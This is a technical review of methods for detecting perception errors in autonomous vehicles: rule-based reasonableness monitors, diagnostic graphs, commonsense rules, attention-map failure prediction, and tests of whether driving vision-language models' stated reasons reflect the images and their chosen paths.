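The monitor classifies the perception "a woman crossing the street" as reasonable because a woman is a person, people are animate, and people are found near streets. In *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, Gilpin gives a street light crossing the street as an example of an unreasonable perception, because it breaks the rule that heavy inanimate objects cannot move.

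The monitor treats an output as unreasonable unless some rule supports it, so any gap in the rules can cause a false alarm. It also misses errors that look plausible. For example, it would not flag a cyclist that the detector labels as a pedestrian of ordinary size.

### Settling conflicts between components

Gilpin combined several monitors in an architecture called Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE). It works in three steps:

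1. Programs translate the output of each subsystem into symbolic descriptions. In the version Gilpin tested, the subsystems are vision, lidar and "tactics", which covers braking, steering and power.
2. A reasonableness monitor checks each subsystem's description and gives its judgement and reasons.
3. A program called the explanation synthesizer compares the reasons. If they conflict, it uses a ranked list of priorities to decide which subsystem the car should rely on.

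The priorities are passenger safety, the passenger's sense of safety, comfort and efficiency, in that order. Gilpin implemented only the first. Under her rule, a passenger is safe from one moment to the next if the car keeps roughly the same speed and direction and there is no threat at either moment. An object *x* is a threat at moment *s* under this condition:

threat(*x*, *s*) ⇔ moving(*x*, *s*) and near(*x*, *s*) and large(*x*, *s*)

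The synthesizer works backwards from "the passenger is safe" to the facts that would have to be true. For each object, at least one of "not moving", "not near" and "not large" must be true. If none is, the object is a threat, and the synthesizer adds this to its list of facts as a reason for its decision. An engineer can then query the chain of reasons to see which facts the conclusion depended on.

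The rule is easy to read, so its gaps are easy to find. It doesn't classify a mattress or an overturned lorry in the lane as a threat, because neither is moving. It does classify an oncoming lorry that stays in its own lane as a threat, because it doesn't account for where the object is heading. An engineer could fix both errors by checking whether the paths of the car and the object will meet, but the answer would depend on the system's predictions, which were part of the problem in Tempe.

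### The Tempe crash in simulation

Gilpin's main example is the Uber crash, in which the software kept changing its label for a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. She recreated it in the CARLA simulator and ran ADE on the logs afterwards. This is how the three subsystems came out:

| Subsystem | Description | Monitor's judgement | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | vehicle, bicycle, unknown object | unreasonable: the labels have nothing in common except their location | discount this output |
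| Lidar | moving object about 1.5 metres tall | reasonable: a large moving object | avoid it |
| Tactics | moving quickly, straight ahead for ten seconds | reasonable: steady driving | proceed |

Lidar's recommendation to avoid the object conflicts with the recommendation to proceed. The synthesizer checks the object detected by lidar against the threat rule and finds that it is moving, near and large, so proceeding would violate passenger safety. It therefore gives priority to lidar, discounts vision, and recommends that the car veer and slow down. Its explanation is that the vision system is inconsistent, the lidar data give a strong reason to avoid the object, and the car is going too fast to stop suddenly.

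The vision monitor meets the condition for revealing an error here, because it would have judged a steady, correct label differently. But if the vision system had labelled her a vehicle throughout, its monitor would have found no contradiction, and the lidar description would have been the only warning.

Gilpin had to set much of the evidence by hand. CARLA couldn't simulate a person walking with a bicycle, so she added noise to the lidar data to reflect the bicycle's length. She also entered the changing vision labels herself, following the accident investigators' preliminary report. The simulation therefore has a reliable lidar description and an unreliable vision one. In the real car, however, lidar produced both the useful position measurements and nearly all the changing labels, so discounting the whole lidar subsystem would have discarded the useful measurements along with the labels.

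The recommended manoeuvre is also questionable. The scenario starts about six seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 43 mph (69 km/h) and so roughly 115 metres away. It could have stopped in less than half that distance within Uber's braking limits. The synthesizer's rules classify the speed as "fast" and rule out a sudden stop, but don't include a check for whether an ordinary stop would be enough.

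Gilpin repeated the simulated accident three times to check that the results were consistent. The repeated runs confirm that the program behaves the same way on the same kind of input, but they are weak evidence that ADE would detect an unfamiliar error.

### Half the objects altered

For a larger test, Gilpin used the small version of nuScenes, which has 18,538 annotated objects. A program randomly selected about half the objects in each frame and either replaced each object's label or changed its size by a random amount of up to two standard deviations. ADE then had to identify the altered objects. Gilpin ran the test ten times and averaged the results.

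In one example, the program relabelled an adult pedestrian as a traffic cone. The monitor flagged this label as unreasonable because the object was too tall for a cone. In another example, it flagged a car labelled as a pedestrian because the object was too wide and too deep.

Gilpin compared three ways of combining the monitors: reporting every error any monitor found, always preferring one subsystem, and using the safety priority. The first three columns show her figures as shares of all judgements, so in each row they add up to 100%. The last two columns are derived from her figures by dividing by one half, because about half the objects were altered.

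| Configuration | Correct | False positives | False negatives | False-alarm rate (derived) | Miss rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 14.2% | 14.6% |
| One subsystem always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 6.4% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.6% | 3.4% |

With the safety priority, ADE flagged about 96.6% of the altered objects and 9.6% of the unaltered ones, so it was about ten times as likely to flag an altered object. That is useful when half the objects are wrong, but a detector good enough to test makes far fewer mistakes. If one label in 1,000 were wrong and these rates stayed the same, only about 1% of the flagged objects would actually be wrong (also a derived figure).

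The miss rate may make ADE look slightly worse than it is. The random size changes start at zero, so some "altered" objects hardly differ from the originals, and accepting them is not a mistake. Gilpin reports that false positives and false negatives both approach zero when the changes are much larger than two standard deviations.

A more serious problem is that the test used random alterations, while real detectors tend to confuse things that look alike and have similar sizes, such as a van and a small lorry. Swapping labels at random produces many combinations that are easy to reject, such as a cone as tall as a person. The test also altered only labels and sizes, without removing or adding objects, so it doesn't measure how well ADE would find missed or false detections.

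Gilpin had wanted to use real errors, but most of the detectors that had done well in the nuScenes competitions weren't open source, and she couldn't find a pre-trained model for the nuScenes tasks. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem in the same year by training an open-source detector on nuScenes themselves. The conference version of Gilpin's work, *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), still left other error evaluations for future work.

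### True perceptions that break the rules

The rule against moving street lights would give the wrong result for the truck that carried traffic lights along a motorway. The monitor would reject a correct report that the lights were moving, but accept the car's apparent error of treating them as stationary.

An engineer could add an exception for objects that a vehicle is carrying. The monitor would then rely on the perception system to detect the truck and recognise that the lights are on it. The engineer would also have to add exceptions for things that fall, roll or blow across the road, and each exception would make the monitor miss some errors. For example, an exception for traffic lights carried by a truck would also apply when the detector wrongly places a traffic light on a passing truck.

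Before deployment, a false alarm of this kind is harmless and may even be useful, because a reviewer who looks at the picture will find an unusual scene. On the road, it could make the car ignore something real. In the example of the pedestrian relabelled as a cone, the monitor correctly flagged the label as wrong, but its explanation ended with "Ignoring objects detected to the right", which is where the pedestrian was. A wrong label is a poor reason to ignore an object's position, and Gilpin makes much the same point elsewhere in the thesis, writing that the Uber car correctly detected something in the road even though it labelled it wrongly.

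People also have to supply the rules and priorities. Gilpin's slides describe a program that generated driving rules by searching a document for key concepts. She then checked the rules by hand. She also tried letting a monitor learn new rules. A small robot car drove past coloured cones that stood for traffic lights, and a program looked for forbidden sequences such as red straight after green. If a violation kept recurring, the program added a rule that allowed it. The program made the intended decision on all 15 sequences, five of which called for a new rule.

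Learning from repetition is risky when the aim is to find perception errors. If a detector misread the same kind of traffic light every day, the monitor would learn to accept the error. Gilpin raises a similar problem with emergency vehicles, where a car that often observes them passing red lights should not learn that it may pass them too. She concludes that a person would need to verify the new rules.

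*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that any monitor simpler than the perception system can detect only some of that system's errors. It therefore focuses on position and speed errors, for which engineers can state in advance how large a deviation is dangerous.

### Locating faults with diagnostic graphs

Another method uses disagreement between modules instead of common sense. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) represents possible faults and consistency tests as a network, called a diagnostic graph, which connects each test to the faults that could make it fail. Suppose the camera disagrees with both lidar and radar about the number of objects ahead, while lidar and radar agree. A camera fault alone would explain all three results, so it is the simplest diagnosis. One version of the method looks for the smallest set of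 faults that accounts for the failed tests. Another learns from labelled examples how reliable each test is, then calculates the most probable set of faults.

Antonante and colleagues prove that the graph can identify any set of up to *κ* faults with certainty if and only if no two different sets of that size or smaller can produce the same test results. This is a stricter form of the earlier condition for explanations, because the results must show which parts are wrong as well as that something is wrong.

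*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) illustrates the problem with five modules in a ring, each of which tests the next. A working module tests correctly, but a faulty one may give any result. Suppose module 5 reports a fault in module 1, module 2 reports a fault in module 3, and the other tests pass. Modules 1 and 3 may be faulty, or modules 1 and 2 may be faulty and module 2's report about module 3 false. The test results fit both cases, so the ring can identify only one fault with certainty. In general, identifying *t* faults in this model takes at least 2*t* + 1 modules, and at least *t* others must test each one.

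For their main experiment, Antonante and colleagues used Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator. They monitored four modules: the camera, lidar and radar detectors, and the module that fuses their results. For each of the six pairs of modules, three tests compared the number of objects in the area both cover, their positions (with a tolerance of 2.5 metres) and their classes, which makes 18 tests. There were 16 possible faults. How many the graph can identify with certainty depends on how far the tests can be trusted:

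| Assumption about the tests | Faults identifiable with certainty |
|---|---|
| A test fails whenever any fault it covers is present | up to 5 |
| The same, but it may pass if all the faults it covers are present at once | up to 3 |
| It may pass even if only one of them is present | 0 |

The tests in the last row are the easiest to build, and the experiment with the smallest-set method assumed tests of this kind, but their passes are unreliable. For example, if the camera misses a pedestrian and reports a bin as a second car, its count can equal lidar's, and the counting test passes despite two errors.

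The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, an overturned truck, and two turkeys walking into the road. The simulator supplied the true positions of everything, so the modules' errors were their own rather than inserted ones. This is the main advantage over Gilpin's test. The table gives the accuracy on 165 test samples, first for identifying each fault and then for deciding whether there was any fault at all:

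| Method | Identifying faults, overall | In outputs | In modules | Detecting any fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable faults | 93.30% | 96.72% | 83.03% | 76.67% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.06% | 93.69% | 83.18% | 89.09% |
| Blame the less reliable module | 92.39% | 94.65% | 85.61% | 89.09% |
| Blame everything a failed test covers | 84.85% | 89.09% | 72.12% | 89.09% |

The third row uses a fixed ranking, with radar first, then fusion, lidar and camera. The probabilistic method is less than one percentage point better overall and is worse at identifying faulty modules. Raising an alarm whenever any test fails is a better way to detect that something is wrong than the probabilistic method, which sometimes dismisses a failed test as a false alarm.

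Accuracy also counts every fault correctly reported as absent. Antonante and colleagues report a precision of 85.22% and a recall of 67.12% for the probabilistic method, so it missed about a third of the faults that were present. Precision and recall are more useful than the 93.30% accuracy to an engineer searching for errors.

In another simulation, a deer crossed the road. The camera never detected it, but radar did, and the disagreement triggered an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms.

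The alarm stopped as the car approached and the deer moved out of radar's field of view and into lidar's. Camera and lidar both missed the deer, so they agreed, and the tests passed as they would have on an empty road. The alarm returned only when radar detected the deer again. Antonante and colleagues suggest adding a test that takes into account that an object is unlikely to vanish just because it has left a sensor's view. This would help in cases like this one, where a sensor has already detected the object, but not if every sensor had missed it from the start.

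The two approaches fail in different cases. If every sensor reports a pedestrian four metres wide, ADE can flag the error but a diagnostic graph can't. If every sensor correctly reports traffic lights moving along a motorway, the diagnostic graph raises no alarm, whereas ADE needs an exception to its rules to avoid a false alarm. Neither approach can detect a mattress that all the modules miss.

### Using other drivers as evidence

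Other road users may react to things the car's own detector has missed. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) built rules on this idea in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*. If a group of cars is crossing the junction from the side, the light facing the test car is probably red. If several cars change lanes at the same place with no junction nearby, something is probably blocking the lane.

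A program looks for two or more cars doing the same thing close together within 20 seconds. If a rule then contradicts the neural network, the rule's answer replaces the network's. People can read the reason for the change, for example that cars ahead are leaving a lane where the network has detected no obstacle.

Kimbrell and colleagues tested the rules on the errors of trained networks in CARLA. These are some of the results:

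| Test | Accuracy, network alone | Accuracy, with rules | Recall, network alone | Recall, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights, Town 1, 100 vehicles | 47.9% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 99.4% |
| Red lights, Town 4, 100 vehicles | 35.2% | 40.6% | 7.7% | 20.5% |
| Stopped vehicle, Town 3, first dense recording | 49.4% | 100% | 49.4% | 100% |
| Animal in the road, Town 3 | 93.0% | 95.0% | 0% | 28.6% |
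| Animal in the road, Town 4 | 94.0% | 96.0% | 0% | 33.3% |

The perfect score for stopped vehicles means little because every frame in those recordings contained an obstruction and there was always a group of cars changing lane. A program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100%. The large gains on red lights are partly due to a weak starting point, since the network chose between only two outputs and its accuracy was often below 50%.

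The animal result is more relevant to novel inputs because the networks had never been trained on animals. The networks alone detected none of them, while the combined system found about three in ten, with no false detections. The system applied the rules only to frames where network uncertainty was high, and Kimbrell and colleagues attribute many of the misses to uncertainty scores that did not rise, a weakness that also limits anomaly scores.

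The rules also depend on the perception system they are meant to correct, because the car detects other vehicles with its own cameras. Smoke that hides an animal may also hide the cars swerving around it, and on an empty road there are no other vehicles to observe. Kimbrell and colleagues leave tests on real-world data for future work.

### Running the checks on recorded drives

Engineers can use either ADE or a diagnostic graph before deployment by replaying recorded sensor data through the perception system. They save each module's timestamped outputs, then apply the rules or consistency tests to them. Diagnostic graphs are fast enough for this. The probabilistic method takes about 0.8 milliseconds per diagnosis, so a million diagnoses would take about 13 minutes, plus the time needed to run the modules and tests. The probabilistic method needs labelled training examples, but the smallest-set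 method does not.

Reasons are useful here because engineers can group alarms by them. Suppose a set of recordings produces 1,800 alarms, and reviewers check a sample for each reason:

| Reason | Alarms | Real errors in the sample | What engineers do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone too tall | 1,100 | 0 of 50 | check the height limit against the cones used locally |
| Pedestrian too wide | 660 | 1 of 50 | add a rule for people with pushchairs or luggage |
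| Label changed three times in a second | 40 | 36 of 40 | examine the tracker |

A single anomaly score would mix these cases together, whereas reviewers who use the reasons get to the tracker after 140 checks. The first two groups mostly reveal faults in the rules. Engineers should be careful about switching those rules off, since finding no errors among 50 cones doesn't rule out a few among the other 1,050. As with anomaly scores, they need to review some frames without alarms.

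Engineers can also use the recordings to test whether the explanations can reveal a missed object. They choose frames in which every sensor detected a pedestrian and delete that pedestrian from the camera's output, then from camera and lidar, and finally from all the sensors, rerunning the fusion module each time. They compare the resulting explanations with those for the original frames and for similar frames without a pedestrian. If the explanation after a deletion matches the one for a frame without a pedestrian, the checks can't reveal that combination of misses, and engineers have to look for it with labelled images or staged tests.

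## Explanations from attention maps and vision-language models

ADE's reasons come from rules that people wrote. Engineers can also get explanations from the driving network itself. They can calculate which pixels affected its output and draw them as a map, or use a network that outputs a reason in a sentence. Either kind of explanation could help testers if it differs between drives where perception works and drives where perception fails.

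### From an attention map to a failure score

An attention map gives each pixel of an image a number for how strongly it affects the network's output. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, computed such maps for a network that turns a camera image *x* into a steering angle *f*(*x*). The map is the derivative

*h*(*x*) = ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*

Suppose an image has only two pixels and *f* = 8*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, where *x*₁ lies on a lane marking and *x*₂ on a tree. The map is then (8, 0.5). Brightening the lane marking by 0.1 changes the steering by 0.8 degrees, while brightening the tree equally changes it by 0.05 degrees. In a real network, the derivative differs from image to image, and it can jump when a pixel changes slightly. ThirdEye therefore makes 20 copies of each image, adds random noise to them and averages their maps.

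In normal driving, the strongest values lie along the edges of the lane. In one example, a few seconds before the car left the road, many of them had moved to the background. ThirdEye turns such changes into an alarm in four steps:

1. It reduces each map to one number. This can be the average of the map's values, the average change since the previous map, or the error of an autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce maps from normal driving.
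2. It takes the highest number in each second of driving. (A second version takes the mean, which worked less well.)
3. It fits a statistical distribution to the numbers from normal driving and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile.
4. On a test drive, it raises an alarm for any second above the threshold.

None of these steps requires examples of failures. Stocco and colleagues tested the method in the Udacity driving simulator, where a network trained in sunshine kept a car in its lane at 30 mph (48 km/h). To cause failures, they added darkness, rain, snow or fog on 51 laps. On 20 more laps, they used faulty networks in sunshine, such as ones trained on data with some wrong labels. The car left the track 349 times, and the faulty networks caused two thirds of these failures.

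The baseline was SelfOracle, an earlier tool that looks only at the camera image and raises an alarm when an autoencoder can't reproduce it well. In its original tests, *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures, with false alarms in 1% of normal driving. These are the averages in the later comparison:

| Score | Failures predicted 1 s ahead | Failures predicted 3 s ahead | Precision |
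|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, change between maps | 100% | 98% | 44% |
| ThirdEye, autoencoder error | 95% | 96% | 44% |
| ThirdEye, average of the map | 94% | 88% | 55% |
| SelfOracle | 96% | 75% | 31% |

ThirdEye's false-alarm rate of 5% was chosen rather than measured. Its threshold, at the 95th percentile, allows an alarm in one of every 20 seconds of normal driving, or three a minute. The best version had a precision of 44% in the tests, so more than half of its alarms were false.

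ThirdEye's clearest advantage was on the faulty networks, where the images looked ordinary but the software was at fault. On average it predicted 100% of those failures, compared with 74% for SelfOracle. In one case, ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds before a faulty network missed a right-hand bend, while SelfOracle's rose only once the car was off the road and the view had become strange.

Other methods have since done better in the same simulator. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ThirdEye with two measures of uncertainty on more than 250 failures. The better measure was the deep ensemble. Engineers train several copies of the network from different random starting values and measure how much their steering angles disagree. The uncertainty methods detected 6 to 15% more failures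 than ThirdEye and SelfOracle, and deep ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms. Grewal and colleagues also point out that attention maps take a lot of computing, though this matters less before deployment than on the road.

All these results concern a network that only keeps the car in its lane, so they don't show that an attention map would reveal a missed pedestrian. The map shows which parts of the image the output is sensitive to. If a detector treats a mattress as road, the mattress may have the same low values in the map as the asphalt around it.

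### Models that drive and give reasons

A vision-language model (VLM) can answer a question about a road scene and give a reason in words. A vision-language-action model also outputs a path for the car. Much recent research uses NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, an open model with 10 billion parameters that was released in March 2026 and followed by Alpamayo 2 Super in August. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes Alpamayo 1.5 as taking camera images and the car's recent movement and producing a sentence such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red". The model then outputs the car's planned positions for the next 6.4 seconds. A language model produces the sentence, and a diffusion model computes the path from the language model's internal values.

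The sentence may or may not have anything to do with the path. Let *x* be the images and other inputs, *c* the reason and *a* the action. A model can choose its action in three ways:

| Choice of action | What the action depends on |
|---|---|
| *p*(*a* \| *c*) | only the reason |
| *p*(*a* \| *c*, *x*) | the reason and the images |
| *p*(*a* \| *x*) | only the images |

In the first case, the reason must guide the action because it is the only input used to choose the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) treats this as the strongest form of faithfulness that can be judged from a model's outputs. In the last case, the model writes a reason that may fit the action without having influenced it. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that some driving models work this way, producing the text and the path from the same visual features. Alpamayo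 is an example of the middle case, where the design allows the reason to influence the action, but the model may have learned in training to rely on the images.

An explanation can describe the road correctly without being faithful to how the model chose its path. For example, the output "stop for the pedestrian" can be correct even if the model computed the path separately. A faithful explanation can also be false. If the model misses a mattress, "keep the lane since the road is clear" may be the actual reason the car drives into it. This kind of false explanation helps an engineer find what went wrong.

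### Which errors an observer can catch

Right and wrong actions can each come with right or wrong reasons:

| | Right reason | Wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | The car stops for a pedestrian and gives the pedestrian as the reason. | The car stops for a pedestrian and gives a red light as the reason, but there is no light. |
| Wrong action | The reason is to stop for a pedestrian, but the car drives on. | The car drives into a mattress and gives a clear lane as the reason. |

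A tester who has only the sentence and the path can catch the car's failure to stop for the pedestrian, because the sentence contradicts the path. With the invented red light and the mattress, the sentence fits the path, so the tester needs a view of the road, labels, or data from another sensor. A tester who scores only the driving would also miss the invented red light. The error does no harm in this case, but it shows that the model may have misread the scene.

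Yu and colleagues counted how often such cases occur. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator built from real recordings and annotated 150 pairs of reasons and paths. They called a reason reliable if the images supported its claims, the proposed manoeuvre was safe, and the claims justified the manoeuvre. They judged the safety of the path separately. Their totals give this table:

| | Reliable reason | Unreliable reason |
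|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 91 | 42 |
| Unsafe path | 9 | 8 |

A third of the reasons (50) were unreliable, and 43 of them included a claim that the images didn't support, such as that a vehicle was directly ahead when it was in the next lane. Reasons for keeping the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

An unreliable reason was a weak sign of danger. It came with 47% of the unsafe paths and 32% of the safe ones, so finding one multiplies the odds of an unsafe path by only about 1.5. A path that contradicted a reliable reason was a stronger sign. Among the 100 pairs with reliable reasons, seven of the nine unsafe paths contradicted their reason, compared with 19 of the 91 safe ones, so a contradiction multiplies the odds by about 3.7. The other two unsafe paths carried out the stated manoeuvre. These numbers are small, and one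 person labelled most of the pairs. The scenes were also chosen for variety, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary driving.

A program cannot easily detect contradictions between a stated reason and a path, because the path is only a list of coordinates. In one example, the reason was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road bent right. The car did move left relative to the lane centre, as stated, from 0.96 metres right of it to 0.54 metres left.

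Yu and colleagues therefore gave a language model the path's position relative to the lane as well as the raw coordinates, and asked it to score how well the path and the reason matched. Claude Opus 5.5 found 21 of the 26 contradictions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 consistent pairs. With only the raw coordinates, it found 18 and wrongly flagged 15.

The researchers also collected 15 unsafe paths from hazardous or unusual scenes, all with reliable reasons. Depending on the judge, the lane-aware check flagged seven to ten of these, while versions of SelfOracle flagged one or two. Five of the 15 paths matched their reasons, so even a perfect consistency check would have flagged only ten. The check also depends on someone first removing the unreliable reasons, which the researchers did by hand.

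### Changing the reason

A path that matches its reason may still not depend on it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the reasons of four driving models, keeping the images the same, and computing the path again. If *D* is the average distance between two paths, the effect of an edit is

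effect = *D*(edited, original) − *D*(paraphrased, original)

The subtraction removes the effect of mere rewording. If a changed decision moves the path by 1.0 metre and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6. These are the average effects for three of the models on 349 recorded driving events. The bottom row is the full change in the path when the cameras are blanked:

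| Change | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 (earlier version) | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.005 m | 0.219 m | 0.667 m |
| Reason replaced with dots | 0.098 m | 0.027 m | 0.440 m |
| Decision in the reason rewritten | 0.639 m | 0.483 m | 0.261 m |
| Cameras blanked | 3.28 m | 3.24 m | 2.58 m |

Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path about a fifth as far as blanking its cameras did, and deleting the reason made almost no difference. The sentence can therefore influence the path, but the model evidently works without it. AutoVLA reacted more to missing text than to a changed decision, which suggests that it needs some text but is less sensitive to its meaning.

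Other studies of Alpamayo 1.5 disagree. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene. The path stayed nearly the same as long as the model had either images or the car's recent movement. Yu and colleagues report that a third study, VLADriveBench, found that the model's reasons do shape its actions. Nobody has explained the difference, but the stated reason moves the path by 0.64 metres and the cameras move it by 3.28 metres, so the reason is at most a small part of why the car drives as it does.

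Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with the paths that came with them. When Alpamayo 1.5's reason was to move left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases (46%), which is about chance. On the same recordings, AutoVLA's path matched its reason in 66 of 74 cases. The 46% may understate the agreement, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended sideways, which can give the wrong answer on a bend, as it would have for the rubbish bin. Yu and colleagues, who took the road into account, found that 74% of the reliable reasons matched their paths.

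### Answers from a black image

To find perception errors from a VLM's explanation, testers need to know whether the explanation depends on what the cameras recorded. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with a benchmark they built called DriveBench. It has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs, made from 200 nuScenes scenes and degraded versions of them. The 15 kinds of degradation include fog, darkness, water on the lens, failed cameras and compression errors. Xie and colleagues ran 12 VLMs on clean, degraded and entirely black images.

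The table shows the accuracy of five models on multiple-choice questions. The perception questions ask how a particular object is moving and have three possible answers. The behaviour questions ask how the car itself will steer and how fast it will go, and have four.

| Model | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
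| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 25% | 25% |

GPT-4o did as well on the perception questions with a black image as with a real one. The larger Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT did much worse without the image, so at least some models were using the image. The larger Qwen2-VL fell below the accuracy expected from guessing, perhaps because it sometimes declined to choose an answer.

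The models could guess because each question named the camera and gave the object's coordinates, and because some answers are common in traffic. One version of LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" to every perception question and scored 50%.

The models' reasons were as convincing as their answers. In one example with a black image, the larger Qwen2-VL answered that a car was going ahead because there were "no visible indicators of turning or stopping". GPT-3.5, which graded the explanations, gave this answer 75 points out of 100, the same score it gave the model's answer with the real image. On open-ended questions about prediction and planning, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score without any image.

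People answered the multiple-choice questions on 15 of the 200 scenes. Their scores fell by about a fifth when the images were degraded, while GPT-4o's fell by less than 3%. A model that relied on the image should have lost more accuracy, unless it could interpret degraded images better than people can. The black-image results make that explanation unlikely for GPT-4o.

Some models did acknowledge the damage to the images when the question mentioned it. GPT-4o's accuracy on dark images fell by 13 percentage points when the question referred to the darkness, and Xie and colleagues found that models then more often answered that they couldn't tell. Testers can ask about visibility in this way, but a car's unprompted explanations may never mention poor visibility.

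### Changed weather and the word "not"

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (November 2026), Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar asked six open vision-language models questions that a driver would have to answer, such as whether to turn on the headlights. The models have between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The test used 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no question-answer pairs, and a program derived the correct answers from existing labels. When given the images, the models answered 60 to 78% of the bad-weather questions correctly.

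When a blank input replaced the image, the models often still gave confident driving advice, though they sometimes refused to answer. The researchers then added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes and counted how often the answer changed:

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Answers changed by new weather | Accuracy, negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 13.4% | 36.6% |
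| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 39.3% | 48.6% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 28.1% | 43.2% |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3% | 32.6% | 44.2% |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 27.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 34.2% | 73.4% |

Changing more answers isn't always better, because fog should change the answer about headlights but not the answer about whether a traffic light is present. Without knowing what share of answers should have changed, we can conclude from the middle column only that Moondream's answers hardly changed with the weather.

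The negation results are easier to interpret. A model that ignores the word "not" gives the same answer to a question and its opposite, so it gets exactly one of them right. Moondream scored 60.1% on the original questions, so if it ignored "not" it would score 39.9% on the negated ones, which is close to its actual 36.6%. Qwen2.5-VL was the only model that handled negation well, but it scored only 56.8% on a second set of questions about junctions. Ignoring negation is a failure of language rather than sight, but it means that a model's answer to "Is the lane not clear?" may be worthless even if the model has detected the obstacle.

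Gangisetty and colleagues also asked some of the models to explain their answers in cases that had gone wrong. Correct explanations referred to things visible in the image. Incorrect ones mostly gave general safety advice or invented details such as a wet road. If this difference held up in a larger sample, vague or generic explanations could help to identify wrong answers. The researchers give examples but no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

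### Confidence under glare and fog

A model's confidence could also signal that its input images are bad. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (October 2026) measured the accuracy and confidence of five models with up to 10 billion parameters, including Alpamayo 1.5. They added glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion to the images in four sets of driving questions.

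One measure was the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 are right, the gap is 30 percentage points. The researchers also calculated an AUROC for how well a measure of uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones, where 50% is guessing. These are some results on 1,117 questions about nuScenes scenes:

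| Model | Images | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | clean | 42.1% | 49.5 | 67.0% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | glare | 29.5% | 63.4 | 60.0% | 93% |
| Gemma4-E4B | clean | 38.0% | 54.7 | 63.5% | 93% |
| Gemma4-E4B | glare | 29.8% | 63.3 | 55.1% | 93% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | clean | 50.0% | 19.1 | 51.7% | 69% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | lens occlusion | 43.6% | 20.4 | 60.5% | 64% |

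The last column adds the calibration error to the accuracy, which gives the average confidence if the model was overconfident throughout. On that assumption, Qwen3.5's confidence stayed above 90% under glare, even though its accuracy fell by almost 13 percentage points. Alpamayo's confidence fell along with its accuracy when the lens was partly covered, but on clean images its uncertainty hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

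On 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests, the same image damage barely changed the accuracy of most models. Many of these questions depend partly on knowing the rules of the road, which may explain why blurring the picture had little effect. A tester who used only such questions could wrongly conclude that a model copes well with glare.

### Testing reasons against the road

If a model gives the same plausible reason with and without an image, that reason can't show that its cameras have failed. But the evidence that models do this comes mostly from small open models answering questions. The largest models in the black-image test, GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, date from 2024 and behaved quite differently from each other. Answering questions also differs from driving, even for Alpamayo, which has a separate question-answering mode.

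Another experiment by Manalu and colleagues provides the best evidence that driving models can base their reasons on the image. They used an image editor to remove objects that a model had named in its reason, such as a stopped truck, along with their shadows and reflections. They removed 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. When the models ran again on the edited images, none of the new reasons treated the removed object as still present. However, the new path didn't always follow the new reason.

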